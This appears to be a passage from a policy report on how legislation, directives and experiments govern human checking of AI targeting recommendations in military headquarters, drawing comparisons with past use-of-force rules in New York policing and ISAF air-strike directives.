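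The bill's retraining clause is the best example of a rule that a command could use. It requires "continuous retraining tied to software updates and system changes", and an inspector could compare the date of each update with the training records. The clause applies to "autonomous systems", so a command would have to extend it to decision support. The command would also have to decide which updates require retraining, since software like Maven changes often and a minor interface change wouldn't justify retraining a whole staff. One workable version would bar staff from approving targets with a new release until they had been shown its known errors and had passed a short test on them.

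Certification and retesting also exclude decision support, because they apply only to autonomous weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The testing director would have 18 months to publish standards for the AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". Critics say the directive lacks this kind of pass mark. Publishing one for missiles and drones would at least show whether officials can agree on a number, and a targeting staff could then use the same method.

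The incident repository in S. 4682 suits AI that gives advice better than the House's programme does. The department would have to require reports whenever AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". If the software nominated a lorry as a launcher, the error would have to be reported even if an analyst rejected the nomination. Over a few months, a command that followed this clause would learn how often its software was wrong and how often its people noticed, which is most of what it needs to decide how much checking to require.

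### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a stricter bill four days after Kelly's. S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, has a records clause in almost the same words as Kelly's but without "maximum extent practicable," which shows that the hedge in Kelly's bill was a choice. Under Schiff's bill, the systems "shall incorporate" the records, which must also identify the commander accountable for the engagement.

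Several other provisions are close to rules. A weapon must complete an engagement within a designated time, area and set of targets, or stop until people have evaluated the situation. It may not widen any of these limits without explicit human authorisation. An unmanned weapon that loses communications may not select and engage a target unless an authorised person had already selected it. Operators and commanders must review their training and procedures every quarter. If the secretary cannot attest that a system already in use complies, the department must "immediately cease all use" of it, although the same paragraph lets the secretary offer a justification for continuing.

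The limits on time, area and targets fall between a rule and a standard. Congress would require somebody else to choose the number of hours and the size of the area before the engagement, and after that the facts alone would show whether the weapon had kept within them. The same method would work for decision support. A regulation could require every headquarters to write down, before an operation begins, the minimum checking for each kind of target. One headquarters might write "two sources" and another "one source and a live picture", and an inspector could hold each to what it wrote. A headquarters in a hurry could write down very little, so someone senior would have to approve the entries.

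The HALO Act also distinguishes situations by their facts, as critics of the open standard say drafters can. It exempts certain defences against incoming missiles and shells when there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot and nobody is likely to die or suffer serious injury. A separate exemption from senior review does not apply when a defensive weapon's engagement zone includes densely populated areas. These provisions are some evidence against the claim that context varies too much for anyone to specify it in written rules.

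It is also evidence that drafters make mistakes. The exemption for urgent defence covers systems that defend against "incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars, missiles" and, as a separate item, "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters presumably meant defences against drones. As written, the sentence exempts the drones themselves whenever the other conditions hold. A lawyer applying the text might have to accept that reading, an error that an officer applying a general duty of care would never make.

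The bill also makes a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and requires that person to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". This is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, the definition could make a four-star general accountable for every drone in a theatre of war. An inspector could identify the general in seconds, but the general would have seen almost none of the targets. Naming the officer who approved the target and the analyst who confirmed the label would be a better way to improve the checking.

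The main problem with the HALO Act for decision support is its scope. Its design and review requirements apply only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including those that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action. Like the 2023 directive, it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It separately excludes systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. Either exclusion would cover the headquarters software that labelled the launcher.

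The provision closest to the concerns about advice is optional. Testing "may include" a check that operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject or challenge a recommendation. The word "shall" would have made this check mandatory and required evidence on the question that matters most for people who review recommendations all day, but only for those whose software is part of a weapon. Another clause would write into law the 2023 directive's order to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the Pentagon's AI ethical principles.

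The act's reporting requirements do cover headquarters software, because they apply to AI throughout the department. Twice a year the secretary would have to send Congress after-action reports on significant operational uses of AI. The reports would assess how effective human oversight had been and describe any incident that killed or injured civilians. These requirements are broader and more specific than the House's incident programme.

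### Britain, Geneva and the AI contracts

Britain has gone further than the United States in applying one policy to all military AI. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, its directive on dependable AI, which covers AI across defence, including software that only advises. The directive requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, so there is a named person to ask about a targeting tool that the American directive would not cover. These officers must apply open-ended standards, such as "human-centricity" and "reliability", and work out for themselves what good judgment requires.

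The 2023 report of the expert group at the UN talks in Geneva lists limits that states should place on autonomous weapons, covering the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. These are nearly the same limits as in the HALO Act, but the report introduces them with the words "when necessary", and no one outside the state using the weapon decides when that is. Later drafts also omitted the requirement on predictable effects, a deletion that Human Rights Watch criticised, so parts of the text became less testable over several years of drafting. Because the talks concern weapons, even a precise text would not have covered how a headquarters should check a recommendation.

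AI companies have tried to set limits by contract. Basumallik and colleagues note that the directive featured prominently in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the end of that month and published some of the terms. Under those terms, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

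What this clause prohibits depends on the policy it refers to. Because the 2023 directive uses the word "judgment" and not "control", a government lawyer could argue that it never requires human control, and the clause would then forbid little that other law doesn't already forbid. If the department rewrites the directive, the clause's effect may also change, unless the contract ties it to the version in force on a particular date. The clause also would not limit the most likely military use of a language model, which is recommending targets to an officer, because a model used that way does not direct anything independently. A company that wanted to limit that use would have to write its own condition, for example that the software must show the source image before it accepts an approval.

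### What became a rule

Across these texts, the drafters found it fairly easy to specify who is answerable, what the system must record, when Congress must receive a report, and which events require a new test or new training. They included one outright ban, on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. They did not specify how much a person must do before accepting a recommendation.

| | Reaches headquarters software? | Closest to a rule | Left as a standard |
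| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House bill, section 1524 | Yes | Procedures to identify the responsible people; reports twice a year | "Appropriate" approval, oversight and auditability |
| S. 4682 | Partly | Incident reports, including on targets nobody struck | Supervision and records, as far as "practicable" |
| HALO Act | Only its reporting duties | Limits on time, area and targets; records | "Ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" |
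| JSP 936 | Yes | Named senior officers | The ethical principles |

The strictest of the American bills is also the narrowest, while the House provision covers the most planning and targeting but leaves nearly all of its content to the Pentagon. Politics may be part of the reason, since a firm rule covering every planning tool would have more opponents. Drafters also know roughly what a drone does, but headquarters software can use a list of targets in many different ways, and a clause that suits one use may be pointless for another.

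These drafts would give limited help to the two instructors who disagreed about the officer's 20-second approval of a target. With a records clause, they could confirm that the officer took 20 seconds and never opened the imagery. If the House bill became law, they might have a policy to consult a year later. But no draft specifies a minimum time, a second source or a share of planted errors that a reviewer has to catch, so they could still disagree about the grade.

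That omission is weak evidence that nobody could write such a requirement. Legislators usually leave numbers to agencies, and these legislators were drafting for every weapon and headquarters at once. A command writing for one task, such as confirming the labels on vehicles in drone footage, has far fewer situations to foresee and can correct its text in a week. The drafts do establish that the duties surrounding a judgment can be written as rules without first agreeing on what "appropriate" means. Records and incident reports would then give a command the facts it needs to set the missing numbers.

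## Experiments on vague standards and on people using AI advice

A command that sets those numbers assumes that officers with precise instructions will agree more often, or catch more mistakes, than officers told to use appropriate judgment. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by asking military officers to apply a vague legal standard, comparing how people comply with precise and vague wording, and measuring how often soldiers and civilians follow bad advice from AI.

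### Officers and experts judging the same attacks

Proportionality is one of the vaguest duties in the law of war, and armies have long trained people to apply it. If training were enough to make people apply a vague standard consistently, trained officers should judge the same attack similarly.

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether they do. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public, according to *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the results. The researchers described two wartime situations and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

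They then checked whether people in each group agreed with one another, responded to the relevant facts, and resisted bias. Unlike the lay people, the academics and officers responded to the relevant facts much as the law expects. But neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement among themselves, so their answers varied too much to protect civilians reliably.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, explained the disagreement using a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. Nobody can say what the coefficient should be. Suppose two officers agree that a headquarters is worth 10 units of military value. One uses a coefficient of 0.5 and accepts up to five civilian deaths, while the other uses 2 and accepts up to 20. If the headquarters turns out to be twice as valuable, their limits rise to 10 and 40. Both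 officers have responded sensibly to the new fact, but one still accepts four times as many deaths as the other, and nobody can tell from the word "excessive" which of them is wrong.

Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, and American academics also differed from academics elsewhere. Since everyone was applying the same legal principle, people may learn how to weigh civilian casualties partly from their country or army. An army might therefore be able to reduce disagreement among its own officers by teaching them from decided cases, but the study does not show that any army has done this.

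Legal experts' own preferences also affect how they apply such standards in peacetime. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experimental study of proportionality in constitutional law, concluded that experts' judgments depend jointly on the facts of the case and the policies they favour. The results were consistent across two versions of the legal test. Replacing one structured standard with another may therefore do little to increase agreement if both leave the weighing to the people applying them.

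These studies support the critics most strongly on questions of value. They are weaker evidence about how officers would review an AI recommendation, because a label such as "launcher" is either right or wrong, and officers might agree fairly closely on how much checking it needs. Survey respondents also lack the lawyer, the rules of engagement and the superior officer that narrow the choice in a real headquarters. Still, trained people disagree so much about what is "excessive" that assuming they would agree about what is "appropriate" would be unwise.

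The researchers and their colleagues responded to the disagreement in different ways. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute said that armies should focus on the process before an attack and on investigating civilian harm afterwards. An army can write rules for both without settling the coefficient. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, instead suggested understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the decision-maker's character. That could help an army choose and educate its commanders, but an inspector could hardly judge a commander's character from a log.

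A third response is to add a numerical limit to the law. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an idea he developed with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, under which an AI-assisted strike would be presumed illegal if its expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. They are concerned about how many targets AI can produce. A traditional staff might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could identify 50 a day. An army that could once attack only a fraction of its lawful targets might then attack most of them, causing far more destruction without formally violating the law.

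A threshold would make officers agree about the worst cases, even if their private coefficients differed. But somebody would have to make the political choice of where to set it, and the experts in the 2020 study could not agree on a number. Shereshevsky also warns that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. He acknowledges that his argument about volume is theoretical.

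### Whether precise wording changes conduct

Precise wording may help people agree on what a requirement means without making them follow it more faithfully. In *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) compared precise rules with vague standards in a series of experiments. Rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, but different effects when they did.

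This is evidence against expecting a change of wording to improve conduct by itself. It is also a reason to be careful about applying the first result to a headquarters, where officers always have some idea of what their colleagues do. A new analyst who sees everyone approve labels within seconds learns that this counts as "appropriate" there. In a careful staff, the same word might lead to careful work. A rule requiring a second source gives the analyst something else to go by, though colleagues can also teach an analyst to ignore a rule.

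Later experiments found that ambiguity and bad examples each led participants to break rules frequently for their own gain. Ambiguous wording weakened the social norm against bending a rule, while bad examples lowered people's expectations that others would comply. This is better evidence for precise wording, but the participants' incentives differed from an officer's. An officer who skips a check gains time, or perhaps a superior's approval, and has strong reasons not to bomb the wrong building. The officer's temptation may be weaker, or just harder to notice.

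Precise wording could also make people less attentive. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authoritative rule replaces some of a person's deliberation rather than just adding a reason to it. If a rule requires two sources, an officer who has found the second may feel entitled to stop there, even if the two disagree about the colour of the vehicle. Under a standard, the same officer might have kept looking, or might never have opened the second source. Researchers have begun to test whether people stop gathering information once a norm prescribes an action, and this would be worth measuring among targeting staffs too.

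This work gives some support to both sides of the military debate. Ambiguity does give people room to serve themselves, as the critics fear, but Feldman and Harel's results make it doubtful that a command would get better checking by changing only the wording of its procedures.

### The nine-country baseline

Automation bias is a central worry about AI recommendations, but for a long time most experiments on it were small, American and not about military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

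Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft and were told after each whether they were right. Then they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. After most of their answers, a supposed teammate recommended an identification, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers varied at random whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

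People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was an estimated 20% among people with the least background, 25% among people with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to have made people more willing to rely on it, while a lot seems to have made them more cautious.

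Participants who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who identified them all correctly. This suggests that an analyst who can identify vehicles without help may be less likely to accept a false label from the AI than one who has only learned to operate the software.

But some of the advice was right, so a lower rate of switching is not always better. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether people switched in the right direction. Among participants with weak practice scores, corrections made up about half of the relevant switches after AI advice for those with little background in AI, and nearly 70% for those with a lot. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped this group decide when to follow the advice.

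People switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and also hid more of the aircraft. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the increase came from time pressure. A headquarters would need to know this before setting a minimum decision time.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. Its analysis of automation bias uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

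| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

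The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how common automation bias was, because they include trials in which the AI's advice was right. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% cover only the trials with wrong advice. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled. Cadets were also much better at the task, but the difference in how often the two groups were misled remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

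Kahn and colleagues interpret the fourth row as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is good, and conclude that this was far more common than automation bias. The trial counts cast doubt on that. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so about 524 cadet trials should have included AI advice of any kind. The paper analyses 516, nearly all of them, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. In those trials, a cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting the AI's advice. Since the cadets usually identified aircraft correctly by themselves, many of the 44.4% may be such trials.

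The last two rows show the experiment's closest test of guidance. One sentence about the adviser's testing nearly doubled how often cadets changed their answers, but had almost no effect on how often the public did. This gives some support to the ICRC's recommendation that armies tell users how thoroughly a tool was tested. But by design, the "extensively" tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so cadets who trusted the description were no more likely to receive correct advice. A command that gives its staff an outdated or flattering test record could mislead them in the same way.

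It is also unclear what made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice. West Point teaches them about AI and military decisions, but it also selects whom it admits, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, for which they received a little course credit.

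The experiment probably also understates automation bias in a targeting officer's work, because its advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer using a tool that is right 95% of the time has little reason to expect the next label to be wrong. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, such as failing to notice a launcher because the software never flagged it.

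### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July, took a more realistic approach, using a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. According to the abstract that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

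Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

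The study is still a serious problem for the claim that officers will naturally defer to a machine. Its participants were military personnel viewing a screen close to the real one, and they became more suspicious of the software as the danger to civilians grew. Critics who rely on automation bias as a general human tendency now have to specify when it occurs.

But the main comparison was between two sources of information, and officers might trust software less than they trust a human analyst and still check both too little. An experiment also can't easily reproduce the two-hundredth recommendation of a shift, when the previous 199 were fine and the commander is waiting. So the results are better evidence about officers' initial attitude to AI than about their habits after months of using it.

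The effect of the extra detail is also open to interpretation. According to the abstract, features explaining the AI's output promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". The explanations helped if officers became more willing to approve sound strikes but no more willing to approve mistaken ones. If officers approved both more often, the explanations only made the software more persuasive.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) also studied serving officers, but it measured their trust in AI instead of their decisions about particular targets. It surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI used for strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find out which ones affect people's opinions. Oversight was one of the factors that affected the officers' trust. Knowing this could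 help a command introduce a tool its officers will accept, but officers may check a tool less if they trust it because it is well supervised.

### Explanations, required steps and first answers

Civilian experiments show why it is a mistake to judge a procedure by how often people follow or reject the software's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how an AI broke down and explained its advice. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice (20.8% of all trials, compared with 9.7% in which they rejected incorrect advice). The presentation changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

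A command could easily misread a result like this. If officers reject twice as many recommendations after it introduces a new screen, they may be rejecting more correct recommendations along with the wrong ones rather than judging more independently. Requiring officers to reject a minimum share would be worse still. The evaluator needs to know which recommendations were wrong, and planting errors is one way to do that.

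Required steps have a somewhat better record. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites work by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes. Combining an AI that explained itself with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

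This supports rules that require independent verification, such as "Find the vehicle in the original image and record what you see." An inspector can check whether the officer did it. A rule that only tells the officer to read the explanation might do nothing or even cause harm. The evidence comes from civilian tasks, though, and a doctor considering one patient has more time than an analyst with 300 vehicles to label.

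Another possible rule would require officers to record their own view before the software shows its answer. The standard experimental design cannot show whether this helps, because every participant answers before seeing the AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this design, called the judge-advisor system. Participants give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer, and the difference between the two answers shows how much the advice moved them. The nine-country and West Point experiments worked the same way.

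In the missile launcher example, the analyst sees a box around the vehicle with the label already attached, and so has no chance to form a view without it. The experiments gave people that chance, which many real users lack, so they may understate how often a false label would mislead an analyst.

Giving a first answer could also make people stubborn. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. For someone with an even chance of switching, one more point of confidence would correspond to a chance of about 37%. This is weak evidence, because only 27 people took part and the study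 did not randomize their confidence. But it suggests that a command testing such a rule should count the correct recommendations that confident officers reject.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared a vague human-judgment requirement with a concrete one for people using military decision support. The officers in the proportionality study applied a standard without using AI. The cadets used AI advice, but the researchers did not vary a human-judgment requirement. Feldman and Harel compared rules with standards, but not in a targeting task.

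The gap extends to neighbouring fields. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for analysts who work from public information, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible practice. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which ten expert reviewers judged fabricated threat reports genuine as often as they did real ones. It was still unclear when reviewers catch errors and when they merely approve them.

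In the missing experiment, researchers would randomly assign officers from working targeting staffs to two groups with the same software, workload and deadline. They would tell one group to use appropriate judgment and require the other to open the source image, compare the label with a second source and record what that source showed. Each officer might review 200 recommendations, ten of them false. The researchers would count the false targets each group approved and the good ones it rejected, time each review, and note whether officers looked at anything the rule did not require.

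Such a study would not need to be very large. With 50 officers in each group, each group would face 500 planted errors. If one group caught 350 and the other 400, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, even if some officers were consistently better than others. *Black Box Warfare* recruited 20 times as many people. Running the test at two speeds would show whether either instruction stops working when officers are in a hurry. Another group could record a first judgment before seeing the label.

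If the officers with the concrete instruction caught more false targets without rejecting many more valid ones, the critics would have direct evidence for their main claim. If both groups did equally well, a concrete rule might still be worth having because investigators could enforce it, but its supporters would have to stop claiming that it catches more errors.

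## What happened when other use-of-force standards became rules

Police departments and armies have sometimes replaced a loose limit on force with a tighter one and then counted the dead and injured. Their records are the closest substitute for the missing experiment, but an imperfect one. The new wording usually came with new training, new reviewers or a new commander, and nobody can fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the wording.

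### New York's firearms order of 1972

State law allowed New York police officers to shoot to defend life or to arrest people for certain serious crimes, including arson, kidnapping and burglary of an occupied home at night, according to The New York Times' *Not-So-Trigger-Happy New York City Police Officers*. The law named the crimes but left officers to decide whether to shoot at a fleeing burglar. Criminal courts rarely punished a bad decision. *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (Fyfe, 1978) cites an earlier study in which only three of 1,500 police shooters received criminal punishment.

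In August 1972 the police department issued a stricter order of its own. It banned warning shots and firing at or from a moving vehicle unless the people inside were using deadly force with something other than the vehicle. The vehicle rule meant an officer could not shoot a driver for trying to run someone down. The ban on warning shots had no exception. A witness could tell whether an officer had broken either rule. Other parts of the order were still standards, such as the duty to try "every other reasonable means" before firing. A new board, chaired by the department's highest-ranking officer, reviewed every shot.

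Fyfe compared the 85 weeks before the order with the 176 weeks after it.

| Weekly average | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers who reported firing, for any reason | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| Officers who fired to defend life, leaving out warning shots | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Officers who fired to stop a crime or an escape, leaving out warning shots | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Opponents wounded | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Opponents killed | 1.6 | 1.0 |
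| Officers injured in the line of duty | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Officers killed in the line of duty | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A drop in warning shots accounted for more than half of the fall in the first row, but officers may have relabelled some warning shots as accidents. Fyfe found that after the ban there was a large and unexpected increase in accidental shots into the air by officers who said they had tripped on a kerb while chasing a suspect. The board generally recommended discipline for a warning shot but only retraining for an accident. Injuries and deaths are harder to disguise, and the numbers of people wounded and killed both fell by more than a third.

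Shots fired to stop a crime or an escape fell most steeply. Officers most often had a choice in these cases, so a rule could change their behavior more.

Police who opposed such rules had predicted that officers would hesitate and get hurt, but officer injuries and deaths fell. This is good evidence against a large increase in danger. It doesn't prove that the order made officers safer, because only 30 officers died in the five years, and a militant group, the Black Liberation Army, had attacked police more often before the order than after it.

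A drop in crime does not explain the change, because homicides stayed almost level between 1972 and 1975 and arrests for violent felonies rose by 18%. A more serious problem is that shootings peaked in May and June of 1972 and were already lower in July and August, mostly before the order took effect. A count that starts near a peak often falls without any intervention. Fyfe had reliable data for only 19 months before the order, too few to show what was normal.

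The study also cannot separate the effect of the order's wording from the effect of the review board. By August 1976 the board had decided 2,155 cases. It found 71% of the shootings within the law and department guidelines, sent 18% of the cases for retraining and recommended discipline in 8%. When the department clarified the order in 1973 and added local review boards, shootings declined for another six months, although the clarification barely changed what officers were allowed to do. This suggests that review mattered at least as much as the order's wording.

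Later claims about the order's effects are harder to assess. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF, 2020) credits the ban on shooting at vehicles with an immediate, sharp reduction in shootings, but Fyfe's figures do not isolate that ban's effect. The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) reports that New York officers fired 2,510 shots in 1972 and an average of 343 a year from 2008 to 2010, but too much else changed in those decades to attribute the decline to one order. The department also never dropped its standards, and a later version of the NYPD patrol guide still limited officers to the "minimal amount of force" needed to protect life.

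### Stricter and looser departments

Comparing many departments avoids relying on a single city's unusual year. Fyfe (1988), in *Police Shooting*, found that shooting rates varied widely across ten large jurisdictions. Differences in their surroundings did not explain the variation, but police policies and philosophies seemed to matter a good deal. The earlier gap between New York and Philadelphia came largely from shootings in which the police apparently had a choice about whether to fire.

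*Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, by Jennings and Rubado, compared more than 1,100 police departments, using 5,141 fatal shootings between 2000 and 2015. Only one policy was associated with a significant difference in deaths. Departments that required officers to file a report whenever they drew a gun, even if they did not fire, killed fewer people. In an article for the politics site Good Authority, Jennings and Rubado estimated that this requirement would have saved at least 40 lives in the ten departments with the highest death rates. They found no relationship between the requirement and the rate at which officers were killed.

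This result matters for the military debate because the reporting requirement leaves the standard for drawing a gun open and only makes officers account for their decisions. Jennings and Rubado suggest that the paperwork may make officers hesitate, or may signal that their department wants less force.

They also warn that the association does not prove cause. Careful departments may be more likely to adopt the policy, and the data on policies come from a single survey in 2013, while the deaths cover 16 years. Evidence from within one department would help, and there is a little from Dallas. Shootings there fell gradually and permanently after officers had to start reporting when they pointed a gun, according to a summary of Wesley Jennings's research in *Use of force policies associated with less police violence* by Campaign Zero, which campaigns for such policies.

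*Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics* (Shelfer, 2024), a newer comparison of 114 large city departments, found that those with more restrictive policies did not use force less often or cause fewer injuries and deaths. The study was too small to detect modest effects, and it could examine injuries and deaths in only 42 departments, but it is evidence against expecting large improvements from new wording alone. Researchers will be able to keep studying the question for some time, because American departments still have very different rules, as *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (Sutton and Dahir, 2025) found in a survey of 100 cities.

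A targeting staff could copy the reporting requirement almost unchanged. Officers would write a short note whenever they approved an AI recommendation without opening the source image, and a supervisor would read the notes.

New York's review board would be much harder to copy. It decided about ten cases a week. A headquarters that received 150 recommendations a day would produce as many cases in 15 days as the board decided in four years, so reviewers could examine only a sample. A careless approval also leaves only a log entry, whereas a gunshot in a crowded city tends to attract witnesses.

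The New York order was also easier to follow than a rule requiring an analyst to check a label. Officers can obey a ban on warning shots by not firing them, but an analyst has to do the check well, and the police studies are not evidence that a rule can achieve that.

### Air strikes in Afghanistan

In May 2009, American aircraft bombed the Afghan village of Garani during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians. US Central Command investigated and concluded that the strikes were lawful, so the law's open-ended duties had permitted a result that commanders did not want to repeat. Central Command also recommended tactics that made avoiding civilian casualties a basic part of success, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reported.

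Commanders of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued tactical directives in 2007 and 2008 that mainly urged care in using lethal force. In July 2009 a new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, told leaders to "scrutinize and limit" air support against homes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*. That is still a standard, but he also allowed the bombing of residential compounds only under very limited conditions. Officials said troops would break off fights with militants hiding among villagers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. to limit air power in Afghanistan* (2009). The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the goal was to reserve close air support for forces in imminent danger of being overrun.

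General David Petraeus replaced this text on 1 August 2010 with one that was closer to a rule (ISAF, 2010). Before any air strike or artillery fire, the approving commander "must determine that no civilians are present". A commander who could not assess the risk that civilians were present had to hold fire, except in two situations involving danger to the troops, which ISAF kept secret. Commanders could also no longer assume that a building was empty because an earlier strike had damaged it.

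Civilian deaths caused by ISAF and its Afghan allies fell from 828 in 2008 to 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, according to the UN mission in Afghanistan. Deaths from air attacks, which the directives were meant to reduce, fell by about half between 2009 and 2010. The number of American troops grew greatly in the same years, so the decline was not due to fewer soldiers fighting.

Other changes could explain part of the drop in deaths. The ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* credits both the directive and later refinements in tactics, procedures and pre-deployment training. Commanders may also have relied less on bombs because they had more troops on the ground. And deaths were already lower in 2009, when the McChrystal directive was in force for only six months.

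Insurgents, meanwhile, killed more civilians each year, from 1,160 in 2008 to 2,080 in 2010, so total civilian deaths rose. The yearly totals can't settle whether this happened because restraint let insurgents survive to kill again, as a critic of the directives could argue, or because insurgents chose to plant more bombs for reasons unrelated to the directives, as a defender could answer.

Soldiers complained that subordinate commanders had been adding their own limits, which kept troops under fire from getting help that the directive allowed. Petraeus responded by forbidding those commanders to restrict the guidance further without his approval. He also repeated that the guidance did not take away the right of self-defence.

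Limits can tighten as they pass down the chain of command, because an officer who refuses a justified strike seldom faces an investigation, while one who approves a strike that kills a family probably will. If the top headquarters accepted a 5% chance that civilians are present, a brigade might insist on 3% to be safe, and a battalion on 1%. The troops calling for help would then face a stricter limit than the top headquarters had set.

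Critics of open standards mostly worry that officers will check too little, but the Afghan complaint shows that loose wording combined with fear of blame can also make officers too cautious. After a scandal, a targeting staff might reject most AI recommendations, including the good ones. A command could guard against both too little checking and too much caution by setting a minimum check and, as Petraeus did, barring lower headquarters from adding approval steps without permission.

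The directives also give some evidence on whether rules can keep up with events. ISAF commanders revised them repeatedly, and General John Allen issued another version in November 2011 (ISAF's *Tactical Directive* (2011)). A single commander controlled the text and could change it in weeks. But Petraeus wrote that senior commanders "cannot anticipate every engagement" and that he expected troops to use their best judgment.

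His most useful idea for decision support is to specify what to do when in doubt. An analyst told to "use appropriate judgment" still doesn't know what to do if the imagery is too blurred to confirm a label. A rule modelled on the 2010 directive would forbid approval unless the analyst could confirm the label, with a short list of exceptions, such as a launcher about to fire. Such a rule should work better at a headquarters than in a firefight.

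### From proportionality to a casualty number

Before 2001, applying the law's test of proportionality was "largely a judgment call", the retired Air Force colonel Peter Gersten told Defense Daily.

Gersten was running Predator drone operations on 7 October 2001, when an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car. A military lawyer in Florida blocked the strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians, and Omar escaped. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree in advance on limits on expected civilian deaths, so that a commander with a limit of six could strike a target surrounded by four people without another argument.

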